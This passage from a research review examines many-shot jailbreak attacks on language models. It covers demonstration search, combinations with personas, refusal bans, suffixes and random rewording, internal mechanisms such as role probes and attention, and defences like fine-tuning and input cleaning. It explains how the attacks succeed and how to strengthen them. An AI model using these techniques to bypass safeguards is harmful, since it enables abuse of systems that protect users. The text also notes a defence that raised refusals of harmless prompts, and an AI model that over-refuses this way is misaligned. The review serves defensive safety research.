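Choosing demonstrations carefully mattered most on the models that resisted random ones. On Llama 3.1, random demonstrations produced most of the improvement. Greedy and random search scored the same number of candidate prompts at eight shots, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But random search did far worse here than in Zheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 2. Hua and Wei used different demonstrations, ordinary user requests and a different target opening. They therefore show that greedy search is better in their setup, but don't establish that it beats the original attack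 as its designers ran it.

They credit the improvement partly to position, because the search places the first demonstration it chooses next to the request, where they expect it to have the most influence. They did not test this by shuffling the selected demonstrations. Ma and colleagues did shuffle many-shot prompts, but their demonstrations were drawn at random. According to the model judge, 80% to 90% of the prompts that succeeded on Llama 3.1 still worked in a new order, as did 65% to 80% of those that succeeded on GLM-4. Order may matter more in a short prompt when a search has chosen each demonstration for its position.

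The method's main reported success rate, about 90%, counts an attack as successful if at least one of 16 responses succeeds. With the longer sequence and eight demonstrations, this rate was 90% on Llama 2 and 94% on Llama 3, while the share of individual responses that succeeded was 36.1% and 30.8%, respectively. On Llama 3, the longer sequence already reached 80% without demonstrations when measured over 16 responses.

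The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Hua and Wei's comparison on Llama 2, an attack that uses a second model to rewrite the request succeeded in 2.8% of responses, while an attack based on persuasion succeeded in 1.9%. Over 16 responses per request, however, the rewriting attack succeeded at least once on 6% of requests and the persuasion attack on 38%. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal between a nested-fiction attack and a rewriting attack when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. PANDAS was allowed three attempts, compared with 16 here, so the two methods cannot be compared directly.

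Greedy search is also less suited to many-shot prompts because each step processes a longer prompt. For N demonstrations of equal length, its computation grows with N(N + 1)/2, while that of random search grows only with N if the number of steps stays fixed. Hua and Wei estimate that greedy search needs about 56% as much computation as random search at eight shots. With the same settings, the two would need equal computation at 15 shots, and greedy search would need about eight times as much at 128 shots.

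## Experiments that combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks

PANDAS and the demonstration searches change the many-shot prompt itself. Other experiments add a second jailbreak that can also work alone, such as a persona instruction, an optimised string of characters or random changes to the text. Adding one often raises the success rate, but the two jailbreaks can also interfere with each other. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, an instruction that had succeeded on 97% of requests stopped working entirely when 64 harmful examples were added.

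### What a fair comparison needs

A full test of a combination has four conditions: a plain request, the demonstrations alone, the other jailbreak alone, and both together. All four need the same requests and judge. If researchers don't test the other jailbreak on its own, the combination's high success rate could be due entirely to that jailbreak.

Each condition also needs the same number of attempts. Suppose a many-shot prompt succeeds on 30% of requests and a persona on 20%. An attacker who tries one and then the other succeeds on between 30% and 50% of requests, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on. A combined prompt that succeeds on 40% in two attempts may therefore be no better than using the attacks separately.

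Repeated attempts can account for most of an attack's success. In PAIR, one language model writes a disguised version of a request and refines it until the target model complies. *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success against GPT-3.5 to sampling many first drafts rather than to refining them.

The choice of target model also affects whether an experiment can detect attacks reinforcing each other. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of chained prompt transformations, deliberately uses three models that refuse direct requests but do not block every weak attack: DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. On a model that blocks everything, two attacks could reinforce each other without producing a single success. However, results on these three models provide little evidence about better-defended ones.

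### A compliant opening added to every demonstration

Anil and colleagues tested two combinations in the 2024 study. The first used a "competing objectives" attack, which, like the approving remarks in PANDAS, exploits the conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm. In the example in their main text, a harmful request also specifies how the answer should begin, so refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless on its own.

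Their appendix describes a stronger version, in which they wrote the compliant opening themselves under the assistant's tag and added it to every demonstration and to the final request. The baseline prompt used the tags that Claude 2.0 had seen in training, so the model may have treated the opening as its own words, which is the effect Virtual Context is designed to produce.

On requests about illegal or regulated goods, the addition increased the share of harmful responses at every number of shots tested. It also lowered the NLL of the stored answers. Part of that drop may be automatic, because the NLL normally reflects how unlikely the model is to start a compliant answer, and here the prompt already supplied the start. This measurement problem does not affect the share of harmful responses.

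The opening strengthens a many-shot attack, at least on one model and one category of request. Anil and colleagues give no success rate for the opening without demonstrations, so the result does not show whether the opening and the many-shot attack reinforce each other. It also does not show where the opening has its effect. The opening could work by starting the final answer, or the model could learn from the demonstrations that harmful text follows those words. Adding the opening only to the final request would help distinguish these explanations.

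Anil and colleagues treat the gain from adding a second jailbreak as a lower intercept, which would sharply reduce the number of shots needed. They therefore doubt that safety training that only raises the intercept can be a lasting defence, since an attacker could lower it again in the same way.

### An optimised suffix

The second combination used an adversarial suffix, a nonsensical-looking string of tokens that a search program has tuned to make a compliant answer more probable. The search needs a model's gradients, so it requires access to the weights. Anil and colleagues optimised a suffix on single requests, with no demonstrations, against two unnamed safety-trained models. They then added it to every question in the many-shot prompt, including the last, and measured the NLL of harmful answers to AdvBench requests.

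The suffix made harmful answers much more probable when the prompt had no demonstrations, but its effect was much smaller with more demonstrations. The researchers describe the overall results as mixed. They suggest that the suffix's effect depends on its position in the prompt, which changes with each added demonstration.

A follow-up experiment in their appendix gives this idea only limited support. They optimised a new suffix on prompts that already contained ten demonstrations and added it only to the final request. The suffix's effectiveness did not depend strongly on its position when they varied the number of shots up to about 30. Suffixes are therefore not position-dependent in general, though one optimised at the very start of a prompt still could be.

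The follow-up simultaneously changed the prompt used for tuning and the number of places where the suffix appeared. In the first experiment, repeating the suffix in every demonstration may have made it an ordinary part of the dialogue. The demonstrations and the suffix may also have similar effects. If both mainly make a compliant start more likely, the suffix adds less when there are already dozens of demonstrations. One way to test the position explanation would be to put the original suffix only on the final request, after harmless text of the same length as the demonstrations.

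Anil and colleagues also note that they composed many-shot prompts with the suffix attack but did not test the reverse order, and they say that the order could affect the results. They do not explain what the reverse would involve. It could mean building the many-shot prompt first and then optimising the suffix on the whole prompt, in which case the follow-up comes close to testing it. But they report no success rates for the follow-up and do not say how much the new suffix improved on the plain many-shot attack.

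### Borrowed attack prompts on HarmBench

The team members who reran the attack on HarmBench also tried rewording the requests in the prompt using other attacks from the benchmark's published data, particularly attacks that need access to a model's weights. With 128 shots, this raised the success rate on Claude 2.0 from 31% to around 40%.

The gain of about 9 points equals about 18 of the 200 requests. If the two runs were independent samples, the margin of error would also be about 9 points. Both runs used the same requests, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

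The success rate of the borrowed prompts alone is only partly known. The best of the black-box attacks, which don't need access to the weights, had reached 2% on Claude 2.0. If the other borrowed prompts did no better as a group, using them and the plain many-shot attack separately would have succeeded on at most about 33% of requests, and the combination would be a real improvement. But HarmBench did not test the white-box attacks on Claude 2.0, so it is only an assumption that the other prompts did no better.

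The rewording may also have helped by making the demonstrations more varied. A test that reworded only the final request would show how much of the gain came from the borrowed attacks themselves.

### Personas and other instructions

Kim and colleagues ran a more complete comparison, using one of three instructions at the start of each prompt. The first was neutral and described a helpful chatbot. The second used the unrestricted AI persona from their tests of harmless filler text. The third was a publicly circulated jailbreak that explicitly forbade refusals. They tested each instruction alone and with 1 to 512 harmful examples on mixed topics, so each combination can be compared with its separate parts.

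The table shows the ASR with 0, 2, 64 and 512 examples, in that order.

| Model | Neutral | Persona | Ban on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 → 0 → 0 → 92% | 10 → 6 → 4 → 87% | 97 → 44 → 0 → 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 → 0 → 0 → 22% | 36 → 70 → 28 → 14% | 71 → 52 → 0 → 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 → 0 → 0 → 4% | 7 → 26 → 0 → 4% | 42 → 44 → 19 → 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 → 0 → 0 → 0% | 6 → 36 → 12 → 0% | 38 → 83 → 0 → 0% |
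| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 0 → 0 → 0% | 2 → 10 → 0 → 0% | 28 → 93 → 0 → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 → 0 → 2 → 78% | 3 → 49 → 1 → 88% | 87 → 91 → 2 → 78% |

(For the persona with 512 examples on Llama 70B, a separate table in the same paper gives 85%.)

Under the neutral instruction, the models resisted almost completely until the prompt approached its maximum length. Even then, only Qwen 7B and Llama 70B became easy to attack. Kim and colleagues report that the full pattern of early weak point, decline and rebound appeared only under the two jailbreak instructions. They place the weak point at 512 to 1,024 tokens, or two to four examples here.

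The pattern did not hold for every model. With the ban on refusals, Qwen 7B and 14B had no early weak point, because attacks on them succeeded most often with no examples. The two smaller Llama models never rebounded, and Qwen 72B barely did.

The clearest sign that two ingredients reinforce each other comes from very short prompts. On Llama 8B, two examples under the neutral instruction never succeeded and the ban on refusals alone succeeded 28% of the time, but together they succeeded 93% of the time. The examples may not have worked by teaching the model to comply, since under the persona, a single harmless pair helped the attack on Llama 70B more than a harmful one did. Kim and colleagues did not test harmless pairs with the ban on refusals.

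At the full length of 512 examples, the ban added almost nothing, with success rates within five points of those under the neutral instruction on every model. The ban with 512 examples did not beat the ban alone on any model, and it did far worse on four of the six. The persona did slightly better on Llama 70B, where it raised the full-length success rate from 78% to 88%, or by five requests out of 50.

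As with harmless filler, the decline may occur because the instruction loses influence as the text after it grows. Results from a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fit this explanation. Its success rate approached about 40% at around 32,000 tokens whichever instruction the prompt contained.

The examples may also have contradicted the instruction. They came from the same dataset in all three conditions, so their answers presumably did not follow the style the two jailbreaks required. A model could learn from them to answer normally and ignore the instruction, including its ban on refusals. But in the combination that worked on Claude 2.0, every demonstration contained the added jailbreak. Repeating the instruction just before the request would test the first explanation, and rewriting the examples to follow it would test the second.

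### Random rewording over many attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, combined many-shot prompts with an attack that repeatedly resubmits a request with random character-level changes, such as altered capitalisation. The attack stops when the model gives a harmful answer or after N attempts. They used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every response that the automatic judge had flagged. An incomplete response could count as a success if it contained some relevant harmful information.

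On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time, or once in 159. Randomly rewording the request raised the success rate to 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. A prefix of 100 demonstrations, without rewording, succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Combining the prefix with rewording reduced the number of attempts needed to reach 74% from 6,000 with rewording alone to 274.

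That is about a 22-fold reduction, although Hughes and colleagues describe it as 28-fold. They also report a 34-fold reduction for text attacks on Claude and GPT-4o. Only the Claude result concerns many-shot prompts, because the GPT-4o attack used a prefix optimised by a language model instead.

A comparison at an equal number of attempts is more informative. For rewording alone, Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed

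−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. A curve through the published rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts gives about 51% at 274 attempts. (It also gives 75% at 6,000, close to the reported 74%.) Adding the demonstrations therefore raised the success rate at 274 attempts by roughly 23 points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. It also attributes the faster improvement others have reported at large N to the limited size of the test datasets. This matters more for predictions beyond the measured range than for estimates between measured points.

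The demonstrations may simply make each attempt more likely to work, which would explain the gain without any special interaction with the rewording. If a request has a small chance p of success on each attempt, the attacker needs about 1/p attempts on average, so multiplying p by 22 would cut the number of attempts by the same factor. In the single-attempt results, the demonstrations increased the success rate about tenfold. That estimate is imprecise because the lower rate rests on one success, so the two factors are reasonably close.

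The experiment also lacks an important control, which is sending the many-shot prompt 274 times without rewording it. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so resampling alone might explain much of the 74%. When Hughes and colleagues compared the two methods without demonstrations on three models, rewording succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resampling with 500 attempts. They did not make the same comparison with demonstrations in the prompt.

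The combined attack altered the text of the demonstrations as well as the final request, and it shuffled the demonstrations on each attempt. Ma and colleagues found that most successful many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 still worked in a new order, but shuffling could matter more over hundreds of attempts, when one favourable order is enough.

The combined attack may not cost less to run, even though it needs fewer attempts. Each demonstration contains a question and an answer, so a prompt with 100 of them is probably more than 100 times as long as a single request. Even with 22 times fewer attempts, the attack would then process at least four or five times as much input, though it would generate far fewer responses. The reduction in attempts is more useful to an attacker whose main constraint is the number of queries, for example because a provider limits them.

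Generating several responses to each prompt could reduce the computing power needed, because the model would process the long input only once for all of them. Hughes and colleagues generated one response per reworded prompt. *Escaping Alignment* reports that, contrary to earlier work, generating more than one can make the attack more compute-efficient. That result concerns rewording in general, so the best number of responses for a many-shot prompt could be different.

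### Encodings

An encoding, such as a cipher that the model must decode, disguises a request more thoroughly than random capitalisation does. None of the studies discussed here measures how well an encoding works with and without many shots. Hughes and colleagues mention ciphers only as a possible extension of their method. They intended their random changes to leave requests readable, so their results are weak evidence about text that needs decoding.

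Such a test would need more than the usual four conditions, because encoded demonstrations could both teach the model the code and show it an assistant complying with harmful requests. To separate these effects, the test could add harmless encoded examples, which would teach only the code, and harmful plain-text examples, which would show only compliance. If harmless encoded examples worked as well as harmful encoded ones, the attack would depend on the model's ability to read the code rather than on learned compliance.

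The choice of judge would be especially important, because a keyword check would count a response as a success even if the model only decoded the request without answering it. Similarly, Vicuna often only translated requests back into English in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

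## Evidence from inside the models

Success rates show whether a change to the prompt helps an attack, but different explanations often fit the same rates. Some researchers have therefore looked at the model's internal computations.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Attention heads update these with information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current token and those before it, then copies a weighted mix of what they contain. Many properties of text correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can estimate a property by measuring how far the activations point in that direction.

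### Unfamiliar role tags

The attack on Claude 2.0 still worked with different role tags. To find out why, Anil and colleagues examined how a model represents words that it has never seen used as tags. They calculated the average difference in activations between user tags and assistant tags across 1,000 conversations, which gave them a "user-to-assistant vector".

In 100 other conversations, the researchers replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as two fruits or two first names. They computed the cosine similarity between each new tag's activations and the vector at layer 27 of 60. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Over the first few exchanges, the new tags came to line up with the correct speakers, while the similarity of the real tags hardly changed. When a conversation opened with the assistant's message,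 which does not happen in the model's training data, the model at first reversed the two roles and then corrected itself.

If this also happens in an attack, an attacker who uses a new format should need only a few extra shots. That would explain why the slope on Claude 2.0 stayed roughly the same, but not why the new tags seemed to strengthen the attack, since a delay in recognising the speakers should have weakened it slightly at first.

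Ackerman and Panickssery's results fit less well. On Llama 3.1 8B, invented tags still weakened the attack at its maximum length of up to 48 shots, long after the first few exchanges. One possible reason is that the vector tracks only who asks and who answers. A model could recognise an invented label as the answering party without treating that party's words as its own. The vector can't separate the two, because the real assistant tag marks both the answering party and the model's own words.

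### Style as a cue to who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured roles across the whole text, not only at the tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool output (text that software returns to an AI agent). They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate a token's role from its activations. Since only the tags differed between roles, the probe could learn only their effect.

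The probe nevertheless responded strongly to style. In a two-turn conversation about gardening, Ye and colleagues removed the original tags and marked everything as the user's. The probe still gave GPT-OSS-20B's own answers a 92% average probability of being assistant text and a 1% probability of being user text. The researchers also tested four open models on 200 real conversations marked as tool output. Assistant-style text still had a probability between 85% and 98% of being classified as assistant text.

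On this account, invented answers in a many-shot prompt should register as the model's own words if they sound like an assistant, whatever their labels. This fits the finding that the attack still worked on Claude 2.0 when the tags were changed. The account also suggests that special tokens should add little, but they made a large difference in Zheng and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 and in Zhan and colleagues' tests of forged template markers.

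The two sets of results may be compatible, because the probe was trained and tested on the text between the tags, not on the tags themselves. A boundary token could make the model start answering without changing how it represents the surrounding text.

The account also predicts that the style of the demonstrations matters. The best evidence comes from a different attack, in which Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's private reasoning to a harmful request. Rewriting this text in ordinary language while keeping the same argument cut the ASR from 61% to 10%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered the average probability that the text was the model's reasoning from 79% to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the ASR was 9% in the group with the lowest probabilities and 90% in the group with the highest.

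This experiment changed the text rather than the representation, so style could have affected the probe and the model's compliance separately. For many-shot prompts, the closest behavioural evidence is Hua and Wei's finding that a model's own demonstrations often but not always worked better than another model's.

Ye and colleagues also suggest why long prompts might help. The probability of the forged reasoning being the model's own started low and rose as the model read more of it. They hypothesise that confusion could build in the same way over a many-shot prompt until the attack succeeds, but they did not test this.

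Their own figures give reason for doubt. If assistant-style text already scores 92% after two exchanges, hundreds more can hardly raise the score, so something else would have to explain why the attack on Claude 2.0 kept improving beyond 16 shots. However, harmful answers might start with a lower score because they sound less like a safety-trained assistant. Applying the probe to each demonstration in a many-shot prompt would show whether the score rises with the success rate.

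The link between perceived role and success also appears in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested 2,000 prompt injections on each of two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They measured how strongly the injected text registered as a system message, which carries more authority than other text, and compared the scores with those of 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

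| Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The difference on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the original method, which measured resemblance to user text in its tests on agents, so their study is not an exact replication.

### Editing the representation

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, went further and edited the activations. They studied whether a model represents text as an instruction to follow or as data to process. This distinction is related to who is speaking, but is not the same. They estimated a "role direction" from the average difference in activations between the two kinds of text.

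Their first test used 100 pairs of harmless requests, each with one request for a weather tool and one for a calculator. While Qwen 2.5 7B processed one request, they replaced the part of its activations along the role direction with the corresponding part from the other request in the pair. At layers 18, 20 and 22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases. Replacing everything except that part changed the choice in only 4% to 7%. At layers 8, 12 and 16, the edit never changed the choice, although a classifier could identify the role at layers earlier than those where the edit worked.

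Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the edit didn't turn data into an instruction, yet it still produced more than 80% of the effect of replacing all the activations. The direction therefore seems to carry information about the choice of tool as well as the role. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not compare roles alone.

Reducing activations along the role direction had little effect on more realistic attacks. In 240 runs of an agent handling Slack messages with planted instructions, it left the ASR near its starting value of 34.6%. Doing the same along a direction estimated from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs lowered the ASR to 21.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR fell from 32.5% to 31.6% with the role direction and to 19.5% with the second direction. The second direction was estimated from attack outcomes, so it may represent the decision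 to comply rather than the perceived source of the text.

These results weaken the case that confusion about roles causes attacks to succeed, but they don't refute it. The role direction did reduce the attack success rate from 46% to 26% in a simpler, controlled test. Its failure on the Slack tasks may mean only that a direction estimated from artificial examples doesn't transfer.

Transfer could be an even greater problem in a many-shot prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same edit can have opposite effects in an empty prompt and in a full conversation. A vector measured in ordinary conversations may therefore represent something different after 200 harmful exchanges.

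None of these studies edits role representations in a many-shot attack. A future study could remove the user-to-assistant component from the invented tags and measure the NLL at each number of shots. If the attack depends on the model identifying the assistant, the NLL should rise.

### Induction heads and the power law

Anil and colleagues also asked why the NLL should follow a power law. Their answer starts from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, so "A B … A" leads to "B". According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), these heads appear at the point in training when in-context learning sharply improves.

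Anil and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model around a single head of this general kind. It has three stages:

1. Early layers gather the information in each shot onto the shot's last token.
2. In a middle layer, one head attends equally to the last tokens of all n shots and copies the average of their contents to the final question.
3. The remaining layers produce the answer, and the demonstrations affect it only through that average.

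Let vᵢ be what the head copies from shot i. Its output is then hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. If the shots are drawn independently at random, hₙ approaches the expected value v as n grows, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Now suppose that the chance of a successful attack is a smooth function f of the question x plus the head's output. Expanding f around x + v gives three terms: a constant, a term proportional to hₙ − v and a term proportional to its square. The second averages to zero and the third shrinks like 1/n, so

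expected success rate ≈ f(x + v) + c/n.

The constant c depends on how much the demonstrations vary and on the curvature of f. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of −1, and so does the NLL if the limit isn't zero.

The same exponent also follows from the head's attention to the special token at the start of the text. If that token's attention score is δ lower than each shot's, its share of the attention with n shots is e^(−δ)/(n + e^(−δ)), which shrinks like 1/n. With δ = 0, the share is half at one shot, about 6% at 16 and 0.4% at 256.

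The derivation doesn't establish that more shots help. In the first route, the success rate rises only if c is negative, and the sign of c depends on f. The improvement comes from averaging out differences between demonstrations, which is a rather limited kind of learning. The idea that a model condenses its examples in this way comes from research on prompts with about ten shots.

Several behavioural results fit the model. It weights every shot equally, so order shouldn't matter. Most of Ma and colleagues' successful prompts still worked after shuffling. Benign demonstrations should pull the average away from compliance with harmful requests, as they appeared to do in Dai and Patel's tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4. Repeating one pair should help only through the second route, since identical copies have no differences to average out. Kim and colleagues found that repetition barely helped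 on Qwen 7B but worked about as well as varied harmful examples on Llama 70B.

The model does not clearly predict whether role tags or special tokens matter. They could matter if they helped early layers find the end of each shot, but the mathematics assumes that early layers can already do this.

The exponent is a bigger problem because it is always −1, whatever the task or model size, whereas Anil and colleagues measured steeper slopes in larger models. An exponent of −1 also means that each doubling of the shots should bring half the gain of the previous one. On Claude 2.0, the success rate for deception rose by 14.5 points between 64 and 128 shots, so another doubling should have added about 7. Instead, it rose by 21.5 points between 128 and 205 shots, which is less than a doubling. In three of the four categories, the gain from the last increase in shots was larger than an exponent of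 −1 allows.

The formula holds only as the number of shots grows large, and 205 shots may be too few for it to apply. The simplified model is therefore best read as showing only that attention can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work.

### Attention to earlier demonstrations

Ma and colleagues measured attention directly to explain why approving remarks and corrected refusals might strengthen an attack. They divided the prompt into segments, one for each demonstration and one for the final request. They then averaged the attention weights across all heads and layers and calculated the share of attention that each segment gave to every other. The reference score of segment i is

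Rᵢ = 1 − Sᵢᵢ,

where Sᵢᵢ is the share that the segment's tokens give to their own segment. If that share is 30%, the reference score is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the attention goes to earlier text.

In a 32-shot prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose with each demonstration until it levelled off at around the 24th, then dipped near the 27th. Adding approving remarks produced higher scores from the second demonstration through the final request. Adding a corrected refusal at the start raised the score sharply in the second demonstration, but the effect then faded. Ma and colleagues conclude that both additions reinforce the pattern of following instructions, and that the plateau may explain why adding more shots eventually helps little.

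A rise followed by a plateau would occur even if the model ignored the content. Suppose that all segments have the same length and that each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The reference score would then be about

(i − 1)·ln(i/(i − 1)),

which is 0.69 for the second segment, 0.93 for the eighth and 0.98 for both the 24th and the 32nd. Later segments simply have more text to look back at. The dip could have an equally simple cause, such as an unusually long demonstration.

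The plateau also doesn't match the success rates. In the preprint, the plain attack on AdvBench succeeded 16% of the time with 16 shots, 32% with 32 and 45% with 64, so much of the improvement came after the score had levelled off.

The additions may raise the score for similarly mechanical reasons. An approving remark refers to the previous answer, so its tokens will naturally attend to earlier text, and they count towards the segment's average. Measuring only the tokens that appear in both versions of the prompt would remove this problem. The corrected refusal also moves a segment boundary, leaving the question and the refusal in the first segment and putting the correction and the harmful answer in the second. The model then has to attend to an earlier segment to connect the answer to its question. Keeping each question in the same segment as its answer would prevent this.

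The behavioural results only partly match the attention scores. Approval produced the more lasting rise in attention and the larger gain in success. The corrected refusal caused a sharp early jump in attention but added almost nothing to the success rate in the final version of the paper. If the attention score matters at all, it probably matters mainly at the final request.

Averaging across heads makes the cause even harder to identify. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and heads in language models specialise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes some that link verbs to their objects and others that copy repeated patterns. If one head that controlled refusals moved all its attention from the current segment to earlier ones, the average would change by only about 0.001. A large change in the average could equally come from heads unrelated to refusals. An attention weight also doesn't show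 what information the head copies or whether later layers use it.

Choosing particular heads gives a clearer signal. One method Gupta and Tembey tested uses only heads that tend to shift attention from the user's instruction to an injected one. Its AUROC was 0.95 for successful attacks and 0.69 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.89 and 0.64 on Gemma. But this is still a correlation, because the researchers observed the heads without changing them.

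*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports experiments that disabled attention heads, a kind of intervention that could establish a cause. The experiments used a different jailbreak, which exploits a model's tendency to continue text. On Llama 2 7B, most heads had little influence on the output. Disabling certain heads raised the ASR, which suggests that they support refusals, while disabling others lowered it. A similar test of approving remarks would block selected heads from attending to the remarks and check whether the gain in success disappears.

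## What defence tests and deployed systems show

Testing a defence that removes or counteracts one part of a many-shot prompt shows how much the attack depended on that part. These tests are better evidence of causes than measurements of attention because they change what the model reads or how it was trained. They can also show which refinements still work after a provider adds defences.

### Safety training and the slope

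Anil and colleagues tested whether more of the usual safety training would stop the attack. They measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less probable overall, but neither flattened the slope, so adding shots still made them more probable.

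A higher intercept multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs. If K is zero and the slope α is 0.2, raising C by 25% multiplies that number by 1.25⁵, or about three. This could be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But a refinement that lowered C by 20% would cancel the gain, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

The team then fine-tuned a model to resist the attack, training it on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten shots and testing it with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family gave the same result, even when many-shot prompts made up half the training mix. Neither method noticeably changed K, the floor of the curve. Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective defence has to flatten the slope or raise K.

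After enough fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made the model more likely to give harmless answers, presumably because it already gave them by default. Harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely, so the training had changed the model's default behaviour without teaching it to ignore the examples in its prompt.

The claim that training fails at any length is an extrapolation from experiments with about 30 shots. These experiments also measured negative log-likelihoods, so they don't show how often the trained models would have complied.

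### Keeping user text separate from role markup

Another defence targets the labels that make invented answers look like the assistant's own. A hosted service can accept each message and its role in separate fields and build the chat template itself. Any role tag a user types then becomes part of the user's message instead of starting a new turn.

The service must also delete special tokens from the message text or encode them as ordinary word pieces. This should matter most against attacks that depend on boundary tokens, such as Zheng and colleagues' attack on Llama 2.

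Training can then teach the model how far to trust each role. As Ackerman and Panickssery note, a chat model learns to treat system messages as authoritative, but not text from users or tools. If the roles reach the model intact, it has reason to treat a dialogue inside a user message as something the user wrote.

None of this helps if the attacker can write invented answers directly into the assistant's field. Programming interfaces often allow this because applications need to resend the whole conversation, including earlier assistant messages, with each new request. A provider could prevent it by storing the history itself and accepting only the newest user message, but developers would lose some flexibility.

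Cleaning the input also leaves the dialogue's style and layout in place. In Zhan and colleagues' prompt injection tests, Qwen3 8B could often infer a new turn from the text even without the reserved tokens. Zhu and colleagues likewise found in *MetaBreak* that removing special tokens gave incomplete protection.

### Fine-tuning combined with input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery tested input cleaning and fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, both separately and together. They used attacks with invented role tags to represent attacks on a service that cleans its input. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. Half of the attacks used real tags and half used invented ones.

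The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, out of 100 attacks per dataset. The attacks used 48 shots, except on the third dataset, where they used 28.

| Dataset | Original model, real tags | Original model, invented tags | Fine-tuned model, real tags | Fine-tuned model, invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
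| Harmful requests 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Either defence alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful requests. Only fine-tuning worked well on insults. The judges' ratings also differed for the insults with invented tags, 54% of which GPT-4 labelled inappropriate.

The training examples came from the insults and the first set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning also worked on the other two datasets, so the model had generalised beyond the requests it was trained on.

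Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning the input worked partly because the model was too weak to understand the invented tags. If so, cleaning the input would protect a larger model less. The result would then show that this model needs recognisable turns to learn from the demonstrations, but not that reserved tokens have special authority.

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. On three of the four datasets, the slope became zero or slightly positive, so adding shots no longer helped the attack. A clear downward slope remained only on the first set of harmful requests, at −0.011 with real tags.

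Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their fine-tuned model's ability to generalise to the attacks with invented tags in its training data. They report that without these attacks, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks could also explain the result. They trained on attacks of 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and up to 65 for insults, and did not test on longer ones. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on three times as many. Training on ten shots with both kinds of tag and testing on 48 would help separate the two explanations.

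Ackerman and Panickssery could have run longer tests. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Ma and colleagues give it as 128,000 and ran the same model with far more shots. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the first dataset would start to jailbreak the fine-tuned model at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the available window, but it would fit easily within 128,000 tokens.

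The projection is very uncertain because it assumes that jailbreaks begin when the NLL per token falls to about 1. With invented tags, the original model's NLL was already slightly below that level, yet the model behaved properly in 99% of cases. If the true threshold were that low, the same slope would mean the model fails at thousands of shots.

The fine-tuning did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it learned a new task from examples just as well. Its average score in a test of multi-turn conversation was 7.73, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. But when two judge models compared replies in long harmless conversations, they rated the original model's reply better more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change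 in style, which a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations might prevent.

Other training methods have had worse side effects. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, a method called MUSE lowered the attack's success rate on the same Llama model from 63.5% to 25%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 9% to 28% on one benchmark and from 8% to 17% on another.

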